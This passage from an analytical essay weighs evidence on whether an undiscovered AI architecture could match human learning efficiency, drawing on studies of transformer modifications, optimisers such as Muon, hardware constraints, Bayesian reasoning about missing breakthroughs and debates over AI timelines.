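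Engdahl and colleagues also say that early experiments with up to 600 billion parameters follow "Transformer-like scaling laws". If so, the design can be scaled up, but there is no sign yet that it improves faster than a transformer.

### Spiking networks

Saunders and colleagues also tested brain-like communication more directly, by training a spiking version of RWKV, whose units send only ones and zeros, much as neurons either fire or stay silent. At 10¹⁹ FLOP it reached a loss of 3.06, against 2.84 for ordinary RWKV and 2.67 for the transformer. The transformer's results at smaller budgets imply that it could have matched the spiking model with about one-fourteenth of the compute.

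The extra loss from spiking shrank as compute grew, from 0.34 at the smallest budget to 0.23 at the largest. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would disappear at around 10²² FLOP, a thousand times the largest budget compared. Even then, RWKV's own disadvantage would remain. Saunders and colleagues also trained each baseline configuration only once.

The main attraction of spiking is that special chips can save energy by skipping the computation for silent units, which counting FLOP doesn't capture. But about 36% of the units fired at each step in well-trained models, so these chips would still have to do a lot of computation. Spiking may reduce the energy a network uses, but it made learning less efficient in this test.

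### The largest gain beside the human gap

Chen and colleagues report the largest saving here from a nearly fair test. They reduced compute 2.2-fold with repeated text and 1.55-fold with fresh text. xLSTM may save more on long passages, but its baseline needs better tuning. Mixture-of-experts models may also save more, but many leading developers already use them, so current models include that gain.

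At the middle estimate of the brain's speed, GPT-4's training took 20 times as much compute as a brain uses by age 30. Chen and colleagues project that their best design would cut compute by a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's budget. If that projection holds, the saving would reduce the 20-fold difference to about sevenfold. The saving grows so slowly with budget that, at the fitted rate, it would reach 20-fold only above 10⁴³ FLOP, more than Cotra's estimate for all of evolution.

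The effect on the data gap is smaller still. If a 1.55-fold saving in compute is split evenly between a smaller network and less text, the text needed falls by a factor of only about 1.25, while the gap in learning from a few examples is a factor of at least 50 to 100.

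## Would a better architecture have been found and published by now?

The designs tested so far save far too little to close the gap between people and AI models. Perhaps no much better design exists, but researchers may also have overlooked one, or a company may have found one and kept it secret. To judge which is more likely, we need to know what researchers have tried and whether they would have recognised a good idea from their tests.

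### Most changes to the transformer don't help

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer, but developers have adopted few of them. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) investigates why. The team rebuilt dozens of these changes in the same software and compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters, keeping the training settings the same throughout. They pretrained each version on web text, then tested it on language understanding, summarising and answering questions. They also trained each version separately to translate.

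Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small adjustments, such as SwiGLU, or designs that needed more parameters or more time. Several other helpful changes, including the mixture of experts, came from researchers who had worked with the same software, so a gain may depend on details of the code. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the rebuilt versions. Six replied, and all confirmed that the version of their technique was correct.

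Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, did the same for 19 newer changes. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on twelve tests. They also trained the unmodified baseline three times to see how much its score varied by chance. Six changes seemed to help, six seemed to hurt and seven made no clear difference. But even if all 19 changes were useless, there would be a 62% chance that at least one would seem to matter by the usual standard of significance. After they corrected for this, only two of the six improvements remained significant.

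They then tried 12 of the changes with 3 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points above or below the baseline.

| Change | 1.2 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick: attention ignores tokens with below-average weight | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm: rescaling at different points in each layer | +0.7 | Training failed |
| ReLU²: a different non-linear step | +0.5 | +0.9 |
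| QK-Norm with GeGLU: rescaling inside attention, and another non-linear step | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| AttnRes: each layer chooses which earlier layers to draw on | −6.1 | −6.7 |
| Sigmoid attention: each earlier token gets its weight independently | −16.1 | −18.0 |

HybridNorm passed the stricter test at the smaller size, but its training failed in all three attempts at the larger one. Softpick is therefore the only change that passed both tests, with a gain of about one point.

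This verdict may be a little harsh. All seven of the promising changes that completed training at the larger size beat the baseline. They were compared with a single baseline run, so an unlucky baseline could have made them all look good, but the three runs of the smaller baseline differed by only 0.4 points. Zhao and colleagues also didn't tune the settings for each change, and their version of one method, HyperConnections, left out a part that didn't fit their shared code. The AttnRes paper reports benefits in a much larger mixture-of-experts model.

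Both studies replaced parts of the transformer but kept its usual kind of training objective and trained every version with gradients. They are good evidence that few easy gains remain among architectures similar to the transformer, but much weaker evidence about learners that differ from it more.

### Ten years of Adam

The search for better optimisers, the update rules that adjust a network's parameters, went similarly at first but ended differently. Kingma and Ba published Adam in 2014, and it and its variant AdamW were the default optimisers for most of the next ten years.

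Many people have tried to replace Adam. By 2020, the literature listed hundreds of optimisers. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) compared fifteen popular ones and found that none of the newer ones consistently did better than Adam. Some reported improvements over Adam also disappeared when somebody tuned Adam properly. The developers of the LAMB optimiser had claimed that it beat Adam when each update used a very large batch of examples. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021), a retuned Adam reached a lower loss than LAMB (1.277 against 1.342) with batches of 32,768 examples.

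Muon came next. It grew out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. The parameters in one part of a layer form a table of numbers. Adam scales the change to each number separately, while Muon splits the change to the whole table into independent directions and gives each about the same strength, so that a few strong directions don't dominate.

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, claimed that their optimiser improved sample efficiency by more than 30%, and others soon reported that it halved the compute needed. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested such claims by thoroughly tuning eleven optimisers, and found that many earlier papers had compared new optimisers with a badly tuned AdamW. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in a popular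 AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and Muon's speedup fell from about 1.3 times in the smallest models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

Researchers can also miss a real gain if they choose the wrong settings for larger models. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a network grows. With their rules, the optimizer Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly vanished. They note that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so small tuning errors can decide the result. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports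 a smaller gain, with Muon needing 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW.

Muon's advantage is therefore probably real but smaller than first claimed. Developers adopted it quickly. According to a technical post by varunneal, the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were trained with it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Muon needs extra computation and memory, and is harder to spread over many chips. But when NVIDIA measured two large models on its own chips, Muon slowed the rest of training by only 2 to 4%.

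By 2023, challengers had failed for nine years to replace the Adam optimizer. Muon later did, though its gain was at most about twofold. Muon is a reason to distrust the claim that a long search has exhausted the possibilities, but it is little evidence about whether a hundredfold gain remains to be found.

It may also matter that Muon came from a speedrun, a contest in which each entrant has to beat the current record under the same rules, so nobody can win by choosing a weak baseline. Keller Jordan, who led the work on Muon, said "I only trust speedruns" when discussing new optimisers.

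### Ideas that suit the chips

A good design can also fail because it runs badly on the computers people have. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a network, by the 1960s, and by 1989 they had used it to train networks to recognise images. But ordinary processors then handled instructions largely one after another, whereas neural networks need huge numbers of multiplications at once. Deep networks began to work well only after researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same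 task with two cores and four graphics chips.

So most of the parts of a successful method had been published for decades while most of the field worked on something else. Hooker thinks this could happen again, because companies now design chips around the operations that current networks use. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so nobody is likely to build one for an unproven idea. Her example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly suggests that chips built for transformers may hold back language models that generate text by diffusion.

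As Hooker acknowledges, this explanation is hard to test because nobody can rerun history with different chips. It could easily apply to a brain-like algorithm with sparse activity, which current chips handle poorly. But it is better at explaining why we haven't seen designs that save compute than why we haven't seen designs that save data. If a slow design learned grammar from a hundredth of the usual text, researchers could notice by counting the words it had read, however long the run took. The chips would matter only if the design were so slow that nobody could finish a convincing test.

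### Gains that small experiments miss

Some designs might look good only in experiments larger than most researchers can afford. Suppose a new design needs the same compute as a transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP, which takes about two weeks on one RTX 4090 at full speed, and its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, which takes about three and a half hours on the same card, it would need four times as much compute as the transformer, and most people would drop it. At 10²⁵ FLOP, it would need 1/32 as much.

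Forethought argues that if a gain grows with scale, larger experiments make it easier to notice, even for people who have implemented the idea badly. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, a poor version might be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good version, and the inventors could hardly miss the improvement. So as budgets grow, designs that nobody could have recognised earlier may become obvious.

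The transformer, the largest known gain from architecture, doesn't fit the hypothetical example so well, because its advantage was visible at a very small scale. Forethought puts that advantage at about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which an RTX 4090 could perform in 12 seconds. A different design can still start behind and then overtake.

A new design also has to compete, after perhaps a few weeks of tuning, with a baseline that thousands of people have tuned for years. Wen and colleagues' result suggests that poor tuning can put a design at a twofold disadvantage, which is enough to hide most reported gains. It wouldn't hide a hundredfold gain unless that gain were still small at the scale of the test.

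Byrnes can't rely much on the cost of large experiments to explain why nobody has found a brain-like algorithm. He expects such an algorithm to reach human level on about one gaming GPU, and in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he says that needing so little compute would make it much faster to test than language models. If he is right, thousands of university groups already have enough hardware, so he has to argue that the idea is hard to think of. That is possible, because being able to run small experiments doesn't help researchers who haven't thought of the right one.

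### The delay before Chinchilla

The field can overlook a large gain for years. For example, in 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised favouring larger networks over more data, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected that advice only in 2022.

Byrnes suggests two reasons for the delay. Finding the mistake required many expensive training runs, and the mistake made little difference until runs became very large. A university group could therefore have repeated Kaplan and colleagues' work at a small scale and seen nothing wrong.

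The case can support either side. For two years, companies spending millions on training missed a large saving that only required changing the balance between two quantities they already controlled. An undiscovered learning algorithm would be much harder to find. But as Byrnes notes, researchers corrected the mistake fairly soon after it began to matter.

Byrnes thinks the history of language models mildly supports the view that researchers quickly get close to the limit of whatever approach they are using. But he makes an exception for changes to a different approach, which allows him to believe in an undiscovered algorithm. His position is at least consistent with the failed modifications, because researchers could easily have searched thoroughly among designs similar to the transformer but poorly among others.

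### Little reason to save data

While text was plentiful, a method that needed a tenth of the data but ten times the compute would have left AI companies worse off. So even if somebody had proposed a method that learned from as little data as a child does, it might have attracted little interest.

The NanoGPT Slowrun quickly cut the data needed tenfold, mostly with known techniques. Improvements to the transformer itself no longer come that fast, so the speed of this gain is some evidence that few people had been trying to save data.

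Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, gives a similar account. He says he left because fundamental research into new designs was no longer a priority there, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. He now runs a company that competes with OpenAI for money and staff, so he has a reason to say this. But his account fits what one would expect of a company whose existing method keeps working.

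This may be the best explanation for why a data-efficient design could have gone unnoticed. It explains less well why a compute-efficient one would have. Every AI company has always wanted to train models more cheaply, and a design that reached the same loss for a hundredth of the price would have been worth billions of dollars to any of them.

### Could a company be keeping it secret?

AI companies certainly keep some of their methods secret. Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, which implies that many have never been published, but even the rare large ones are only around tenfold. In the same passage, which Byrnes quotes, Amodei refers to "the basic Transformer architecture that all of today's models use". He could be wrong about his competitors, but he would know what Anthropic uses.

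Some senior researchers' departures from these companies are also evidence that the companies had not found a far better learning algorithm. Tworek left OpenAI to look for models that need 100 times less data. Yann LeCun left Meta, and David Silver left Google DeepMind, to pursue other ways of learning. If their employers already had such an algorithm, senior researchers would have been unusually likely to hear of it and would have had less reason to leave. This evidence is weak, because a company can hide a project from its own staff and may have made discoveries since they left.

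Secrets may also be hard to keep for long, because staff move between companies and rivals work on the same problems with similar equipment. Muon spread even faster because its inventors published it, going from a public contest to some of the largest Chinese models in about a year.

If openly released models quickly caught up with closed ones, that wouldn't rule out a secret algorithm at the closed companies, even though open developers mostly rely on public methods. Developers can use distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a larger and better one, to copy much of what the larger model can do without knowing how its maker trained it. Byrnes cites an estimate that, among open models, the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year, and he thinks this is mainly due to distillation.

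It therefore seems quite possible that a company is keeping secret an architecture that needs a tenth of the compute. A thousandfold reduction would be much harder to hide, because the company could use it to train models far beyond any its rivals could afford to train.

### Companies looking for a different learner

Investors have begun to fund the kind of search that large companies neglected. Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million from GV, Sequoia and Index to build systems that learn from far less data. It estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models, which is close to the raw ratios of models' training tokens to the words people encounter. The company is considering new loss functions and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent. When The Decoder reported the funding, the company was focusing on research and leaving applications for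 later.

Tworek's company, Core Automation, was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion at the time. Its models are supposed to need 100 times less data and to keep learning from experience after their initial training. A hundredfold reduction is a much smaller target than Flapping Airplanes describes, but still ten times what the Slowrun has achieved.

Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, has also started a company, Adaption Labs. She and Sudip Roy raised $50 million for it in February 2026. They want models that adapt immediately to what users tell them, and they are exploring ways to train without gradients. Hooker told Observer that leading AI companies couldn't easily do this work because they divide the data, model and interface among different teams. LeCun's AMI Labs is working on systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions, and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence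 is working on systems that learn from their own experience instead of human data.

LeCun's approach has at least one early result. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta based on his design, moved specific objects on command that it hadn't seen before. The result doesn't show how much data the whole system needed compared with a person or another type of model.

Flapping Airplanes and Adaption Labs have raised $230 million between them, a modest sum in an industry where suppliers of expert training data earn billions of dollars a year. Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested new parts for a transformer, while these companies want to change the objective, the update rule or the source of experience. That makes them interesting, because several theories of the brain would place its advantage in those areas.

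### Automated search

Researchers have also used computers to search for better designs, with modest results so far in independent tests. A program that repeatedly altered designs and kept the best ones produced the Evolved Transformer, which did poorly in the comparison by Narang and colleagues. A later search produced ReLU², the non-linear step in the table above. It gained half a point in Zhao and colleagues' smaller models, too little to pass their stricter test. Another program found an optimiser called Lion. Its developers claimed that it outperformed Adam on many tasks, but after careful tuning, Wen and colleagues found it about as fast as AdamW.

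The search behind the Evolved Transformer started from the original transformer, so it was likely to find similar designs. AI systems that can write and run their own code could search more widely and try many ideas that human researchers don't have time for.

They would still have to decide which ideas deserve a larger test. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the order of the seven promising changes at 1.2 billion parameters did not predict their order at 3 billion, although seven results are too few to be sure. The best change at the larger size had been seventh at the smaller one. A program that kept only the changes that did best in small experiments might well have discarded it, and testing every candidate at the larger size would have taken several times as much compute.

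## How much does the absence of a breakthrough prove?

Nobody has published a design that learns from nearly as little data as a person does. Despite the popular saying, absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, and its strength depends on how easy the missing thing would be to see. Someone who looks round an empty car park and sees no bus can be sure there isn't one, but they learn almost nothing from not seeing a contact lens.

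How much a failure to find something proves depends on how likely we were to notice it if it was there. Matthew Brewer, a philosopher of science, calls this the Probabilistic View and cites Elliott Sober's detailed 2009 treatment of it. If a claim makes some evidence more likely, then failing to find that evidence always counts a little against the claim. It counts heavily only if we would very probably have found the evidence had the claim been true.

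According to Brewer's history of the saying, the geologist Dugald Bell was among the first to use it but didn't always follow it. Some of his colleagues thought that the sea had once covered the land, and that drifting ice had dropped boulders there that didn't match the local rock. Bell replied in 1897 that such a sea would have left traces all over the country, and he treated their scarcity as evidence that there had been no sea. The same reasoning failed for the coelacanth. Scientists thought this fish had died out in the age of the dinosaurs because they had found no later fossils, but someone caught a live one in 1938.

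### Putting numbers on silence

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. To find the probability of a claim after seeing some evidence, multiply the claim's starting probability by the chance of that evidence if the claim is true. Then divide by the total chance of the evidence, counting both the case where the claim is true and the case where it is false. If H is the claim that a much better architecture exists, and S is the fact that nobody has published one, the rule is:

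P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / [P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H)]

If no such architecture exists, nobody can publish it, so P(S | not H) is 1. Let p be the starting probability that it exists, and d the chance that researchers would have found and published it by now if it does. The rule then simplifies to:

P(H | S) = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Suppose we start out 80% confident that a much better architecture exists. Out of 100 possible worlds, it would exist in 80. If past research had a 20% chance of finding and publishing it, we would have heard about it in 16 of those 80. We haven't, which leaves 64 worlds where it exists and 20 where it doesn't, so our confidence should fall to 64 out of 84, or about 76%. If the chance was 90%, only 8 of the 80 would remain, and our confidence should fall to 8 out of 28, or about 29%.

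The table shows the result for other starting points. All the numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| Starting confidence | After silence, if d is 20% | If d is 50% | If d is 90% | If d is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 80% | 76% | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| 95% | 94% | 90% | 66% | 16% |

Two people who both find the argument from the brain 80% convincing can therefore reach very different conclusions just because they disagree about how good the search for better designs has been. The starting figure also has to be chosen without considering that nobody has found a better design. Otherwise, lowering it for that reason counts the same evidence twice.

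### How good was the search?

For a design to become known, someone has to think of it, test it properly, recognise that it works and publish it. If each step had a 70% chance of happening, the chance of all four would be only 24%. For a 90% chance of all four, each step would need a chance of about 97%.

On the other hand, many teams are looking. If 1,000 teams each had a 1 in 400 chance of finding and publishing the design, the chance that at least one would succeed is 92%, and the lack of a published design would reduce our confidence that one exists from 80% to about 25%. But this assumes that the teams search independently. If they are all looking in the same area, and there is only an even chance that the design is there, the chance of success falls to 46%, and our confidence falls only to 68%. The physicist Arthur Eddington similarly observed that casting a net with two-inch holes,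 however often, won't show whether the sea contains smaller fish.

The record of failed changes to the transformer suggests that researchers would very likely have found a better design by now if it resembled the transformer and saved compute. They are probably much less likely to have found one that learns with a different objective or update rule, especially if its main benefit is that it needs less data, because companies had little reason to save data until recently.

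Brewer thinks missing evidence can be useful even when nobody had much chance of finding it. Some kinds of rock that seem to form only where continents and ocean floors collide are absent from the geological record before about a billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern takes this as evidence that plates did not yet move as they do now. Geologists who disagree have to explain why the rocks didn't form or didn't survive, and can then investigate those explanations.

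Anyone who believes in an undiscovered architecture should explain why the search missed it, because some possible reasons can be tested. One is that few people have tried to train models on less data. If that is the reason, funding such work should bring quick gains, and the tenfold data saving in the NanoGPT Slowrun modestly supports this explanation. It will look much less plausible if well-funded attempts at different kinds of learning find nothing for ten years.

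### Existing is not the same as being within reach

People who say that a much better architecture "must be out there" can mean at least three things: that such a design is possible, that researchers could find it with what they know today, or that it is a small change to current models. The absence of a breakthrough counts against these claims to very different degrees. The table divides the original 80% among them, again with invented numbers.

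| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance that someone would have published it by now | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small change to current models | 20% | 90% | 3% |
| A larger change, within reach of present knowledge | 30% | 30% | 29% |
| Possible, but beyond present knowledge | 30% | 0% | 41% |
| No such design | 20% | 0% | 27% |

The absence of a breakthrough lowers the probability that a much better design exists only from 80% to 73%. The probability that present knowledge is enough to find it falls from 50% to 32%, and the probability that it is a small change falls from 20% to 3%. The last falls by the largest proportion because thousands of people can try small changes and have good reason to. The absence of a breakthrough also makes it more likely that the design exists but depends on something nobody understands yet.

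The brain is evidence that a better learner is possible, with the reservations about evolution and hardware discussed earlier. It is much weaker evidence that researchers can find one now. People in 1800 had the same evidence, because they had the same kind of brain, but nobody then could have built a learning machine. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes himself writes that there are dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do, that they all conflict, and that the simulations based on them are toys.

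The brain does help researchers a little in finding the design, because it is a working example they can examine. Byrnes expects that once people broadly understand how the brain works things out, 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them fill in the details. He also thinks the core of the design is fairly simple, but even a simple design can take a long time to find. One commenter on his essay pointed out that the core of a modern language model took many years of research to find, though a 30-page guide could explain it, and that the brain looks far more complicated.

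### Things that people could have invented sooner

Byrnes accepts that very profitable technologies rarely arrive in a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. His few exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has more wood where players tend to hit the ball. These show that even a small, obvious change can go unnoticed for a long time. But nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on luggage research, so people were far more likely to miss a small change to a suitcase than they are to miss one to a transformer.

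Byrnes also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved when he wrote in June 2025, despite a $1 million prize. He says this needn't mean the proof is very complicated, because many elegant proofs took a lot of work to discover. Similarly, researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. These examples fit his argument better than suitcases do, because many capable people were working on the problems.

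Nuclear chain reactions may be the closest parallel. They were physically possible in 1900, but nobody could have produced one before physicists discovered the neutron and nuclear fission in the 1930s. Byrnes asks whether a missing insight could be holding up AI in the same way. It could, and in that case the failure to find a better architecture so far is weak evidence that none exists. But this possibility gives us no reason to expect one soon.

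### How quickly do researchers reach the ceiling?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes a debate about machine learning that is older than language models. One side holds that when people try to do something, they very quickly get close to the most efficient method their data and hardware allow. The other side expects a very large number of possible improvements, which would take many thousands of person-years to find and would together make the method orders of magnitude more efficient.

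Byrnes loosely associates Paul Christiano with the belief that a ceiling is reached quickly, and quotes a thought experiment that Christiano proposed in 2018. In it, good graduate students from 1990 get a big budget and the chips, software, data and other technology of 2017, but not its AI. Christiano thought it plausible that 20 of them could get close to the best AI results of 2017 in three years, which is only 60 person-years of work. If he was right, a lack of new ideas seldom held the field back, and a good idea that runs on today's computers should not take long to find. The lack of a breakthrough would then be strong evidence against the existence of a much better design.

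If many improvements are still to be found, the lack of a single breakthrough proves less, because progress would come in small steps. But we would then expect to see those steps adding up.

Byrnes's whole case depends on an exception for changes of approach, which Christiano doesn't make. There is a sensible reason for the exception, since people improving an existing method can tell after each change whether it helped, while people looking for a different method may get no such feedback. But the exception also makes Byrnes's view harder to test, because no amount of failure within the current approach can count against it.

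The history of the transformer offers a partial test. A good graphics card from 2012 could complete a training run large enough to show the transformer's estimated sixfold advantage over the LSTM in about ten minutes, but nobody published the design until 2017. So the largest known gain from architecture went unfound for at least five years after researchers could afford the hardware to notice it. That is longer than Christiano's thought experiment would suggest, but not very long. Nine years have passed since 2017, with far more people working on the problem. If Byrnes's better learner exists and needs as little compute as he thinks, it must be considerably harder to think of than the transformer.

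### Byrnes and Bouchard

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds a view similar to Byrnes's. She believes that current AI lacks something fundamental and that human-level AI will need new basic research. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, she lists data efficiency as one of six problems that scaling won't solve. The others are planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. Her claim that language models have made no progress on any of them goes too far, because the leading models now learn well from examples in their prompts.

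Knoche first described their conclusions as nearly opposite. After Byrnes objected that the two views sounded very compatible, Knoche changed the sentence to say that they agree about the missing ingredient but disagree about what it means for risk and timing.

Bouchard and Byrnes disagree widely about timing. Bouchard gives human-level AI a less than 0.1% chance of arriving by the end of 2032. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that the new kind of AI would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", while stressing that nobody knows. If "probably" means an 80% chance spread evenly over those twenty years, he would give it about a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2032, at least a hundred times Bouchard's figure. Both could still be right about the missing ingredient if finding it takes until 2045.

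They also differ over how much warning to expect. Bouchard accepts that the necessary knowledge might come soon or might take more than a century, but he sees no particular reason to expect it soon, and even less reason to expect it suddenly. Byrnes thinks a brain-like design would seem irrelevant until at most two years before it far surpassed people, and that the remaining work might take 0 to 30 person-years. He thinks the research literature would look much the same whether the breakthrough was three years away or thirty. The lack of a promising prototype is therefore strong evidence about timing if Bouchard is right about warning signs, but very weak evidence if Byrnes is right.

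The commenter who mentioned the 30-page guide expects more warning than Byrnes does. An inefficient version of a new design should come before an efficient one, and companies could run it on large clusters or combine it with language models. The commenter expects someone to have built an inefficient system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a gaming GPU. If so, the absence of even an inefficient version is a reason to think the efficient one is not about to appear. A reader of Knoche's essay took a position in between. In this reader's view, there is no prototype that only needs scaling, but someone could invent one at any time, and companies could scale it up within a year.

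Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough forecast based only on how long we have gone without a breakthrough. If we know nothing in advance about the yearly chance of a breakthrough, and n years have passed without one, the chance of one in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, gives 14 years without a breakthrough, a 40% chance of one in the next ten years and a 63% chance in the next 25. Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, gives 12% and 26%. The rule assumes that the chance is the same every year, which is false for a field that has grown so much. Still, the forecast depends so heavily on when the serious search began that the lack of a breakthrough can't settle the argument between Byrnes and Bouchard.

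### Birds and aeroplanes

People often compare the brain's role in AI to the role of birds in the history of flight. Birds were proof that something heavier than air could fly. Leonardo da Vinci drew machines with flapping wings in the late 1400s, but the Wright brothers didn't make their first powered flight until 1903. Someone who concluded in 1900, after centuries of failure, that powered flight was impossible or very far off would have been proved wrong within four years.

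Birds were also a poor guide to aeroplane design, since aeroplanes get their lift from fixed wings and their thrust from an engine. In 1900 nobody knew how to build a good flapping wing or fully understood how birds stay up for so long without flapping, but aeroplanes required neither. Similarly, our ignorance of the cortex is only weak evidence that human-level AI is far away. But the comparison also weakens Byrnes's argument, because the successful design may not look much like a brain.

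No one could have predicted the date of the first powered flight by studying birds. It depended partly on light petrol engines, which had not existed for most of the time that people had been trying to fly. A brain-like algorithm might similarly depend on a new kind of chip or a discovery in neuroscience.

A better architecture would be harder to recognize than a working aircraft, so the comparison with flight makes the search look easier than it is. Anyone can see whether a machine has left the ground, but it takes careful and expensive tests to tell whether a new learner is better than a transformer or just had better training data.

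Engineers have also never matched everything a bird can do. After more than 120 years of aviation, no airliner can heal its own wings or find its own fuel. Birds prove such a machine is possible, but airlines wanted speed and capacity, and got both by burning a lot of fuel. AI companies may similarly get most of what they want from large models that need enormous amounts of data. If so, the brain's efficiency could remain unmatched for decades even though a better design exists.

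## Would a better architecture make scale unimportant?

A design that learned as efficiently as a person does could make giant data centres more valuable rather than unnecessary, because it would get more out of every chip.

Suppose a new architecture needs a hundredth of the usual compute at every scale. Its scaling exponents are unchanged, so doubling the compute still removes the same percentage of the loss above E, the part that a better model could avoid. If its advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did over the LSTM, each doubling removes a larger percentage than before. Scale would matter less only if the new architecture stopped improving early or became so good that nobody needed anything better.

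### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for scale comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it keeps improving. Researchers tend to work as if the available computation were fixed, and build their own knowledge of a problem into their methods.

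His examples include chess, where the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when search won. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

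Design still matters, though people sometimes take Sutton to mean that it doesn't. In each of his examples, one design beat another because it made better use of computation. The transformer beat the LSTM for the same reason. Sutton also notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image.

The bitter lesson counts against some ways of imitating people. Sutton warns against building in simple ideas about space, objects or agents. He would presumably expect early success and then a limit from the hand-written program that learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people. But he does want to build in methods that can discover such ideas, and a learning algorithm copied from the cortex would be one. Byrnes's proposal is therefore compatible with the lesson, while a design with a thousand specific innate rewards fits it less well.

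Sutton's evidence comes from a handful of fields he chose himself, and several had the unusual advantage that programs could put extra computation to use without more human data. A chess or Go program can search further or play itself more, but a language model learns from human text, which is growing far more slowly than compute. If text runs short, Sutton's lesson favours designs that can turn computation into useful experience.

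### "Just with big computers"

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company SSI, told Patel that scaling up another hundredfold would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He therefore thinks the field is returning to research, "just with big computers".

Sutskever distinguishes between testing an idea and building the best system with it. In the 1990s, he says, people with good ideas could give only tiny demonstrations that convinced nobody. Computers are now fast enough that testing an idea rarely requires the largest ones. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he estimates would be about two of today's. But he agrees that more compute helps to build the best system, especially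 when everyone uses the same approach.

Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after it had worked at larger and larger scales. He asked how SSI would tell the next transformer from an idea that fails when scaled up. Sutskever replied that the $3 billion SSI had raised was less of a disadvantage than it seemed, because rivals need much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

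Sutskever has a clear interest in believing that a smaller company can compete. Still, the transformer's history supports his view on testing, since its lead over the LSTM was visible in experiments that a gaming card could now finish in seconds.

### Who gains from a hundredfold improvement?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of a more efficient method. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that the same budget can train a better model.

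Suppose a small laboratory can train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the largest can use 5 × 10²⁶, about as much as Grok 4's training used. Someone then publishes a design with a 100-fold compute-equivalent gain, and both laboratories adopt it. In the table, both scaling exponents are 0.3, and losses above E are scaled so that the small laboratory's loss with the old design is 1.

| Laboratory | Training compute | Loss above E, old design | Loss above E, new design |
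|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Largest | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.50 | 0.25 |

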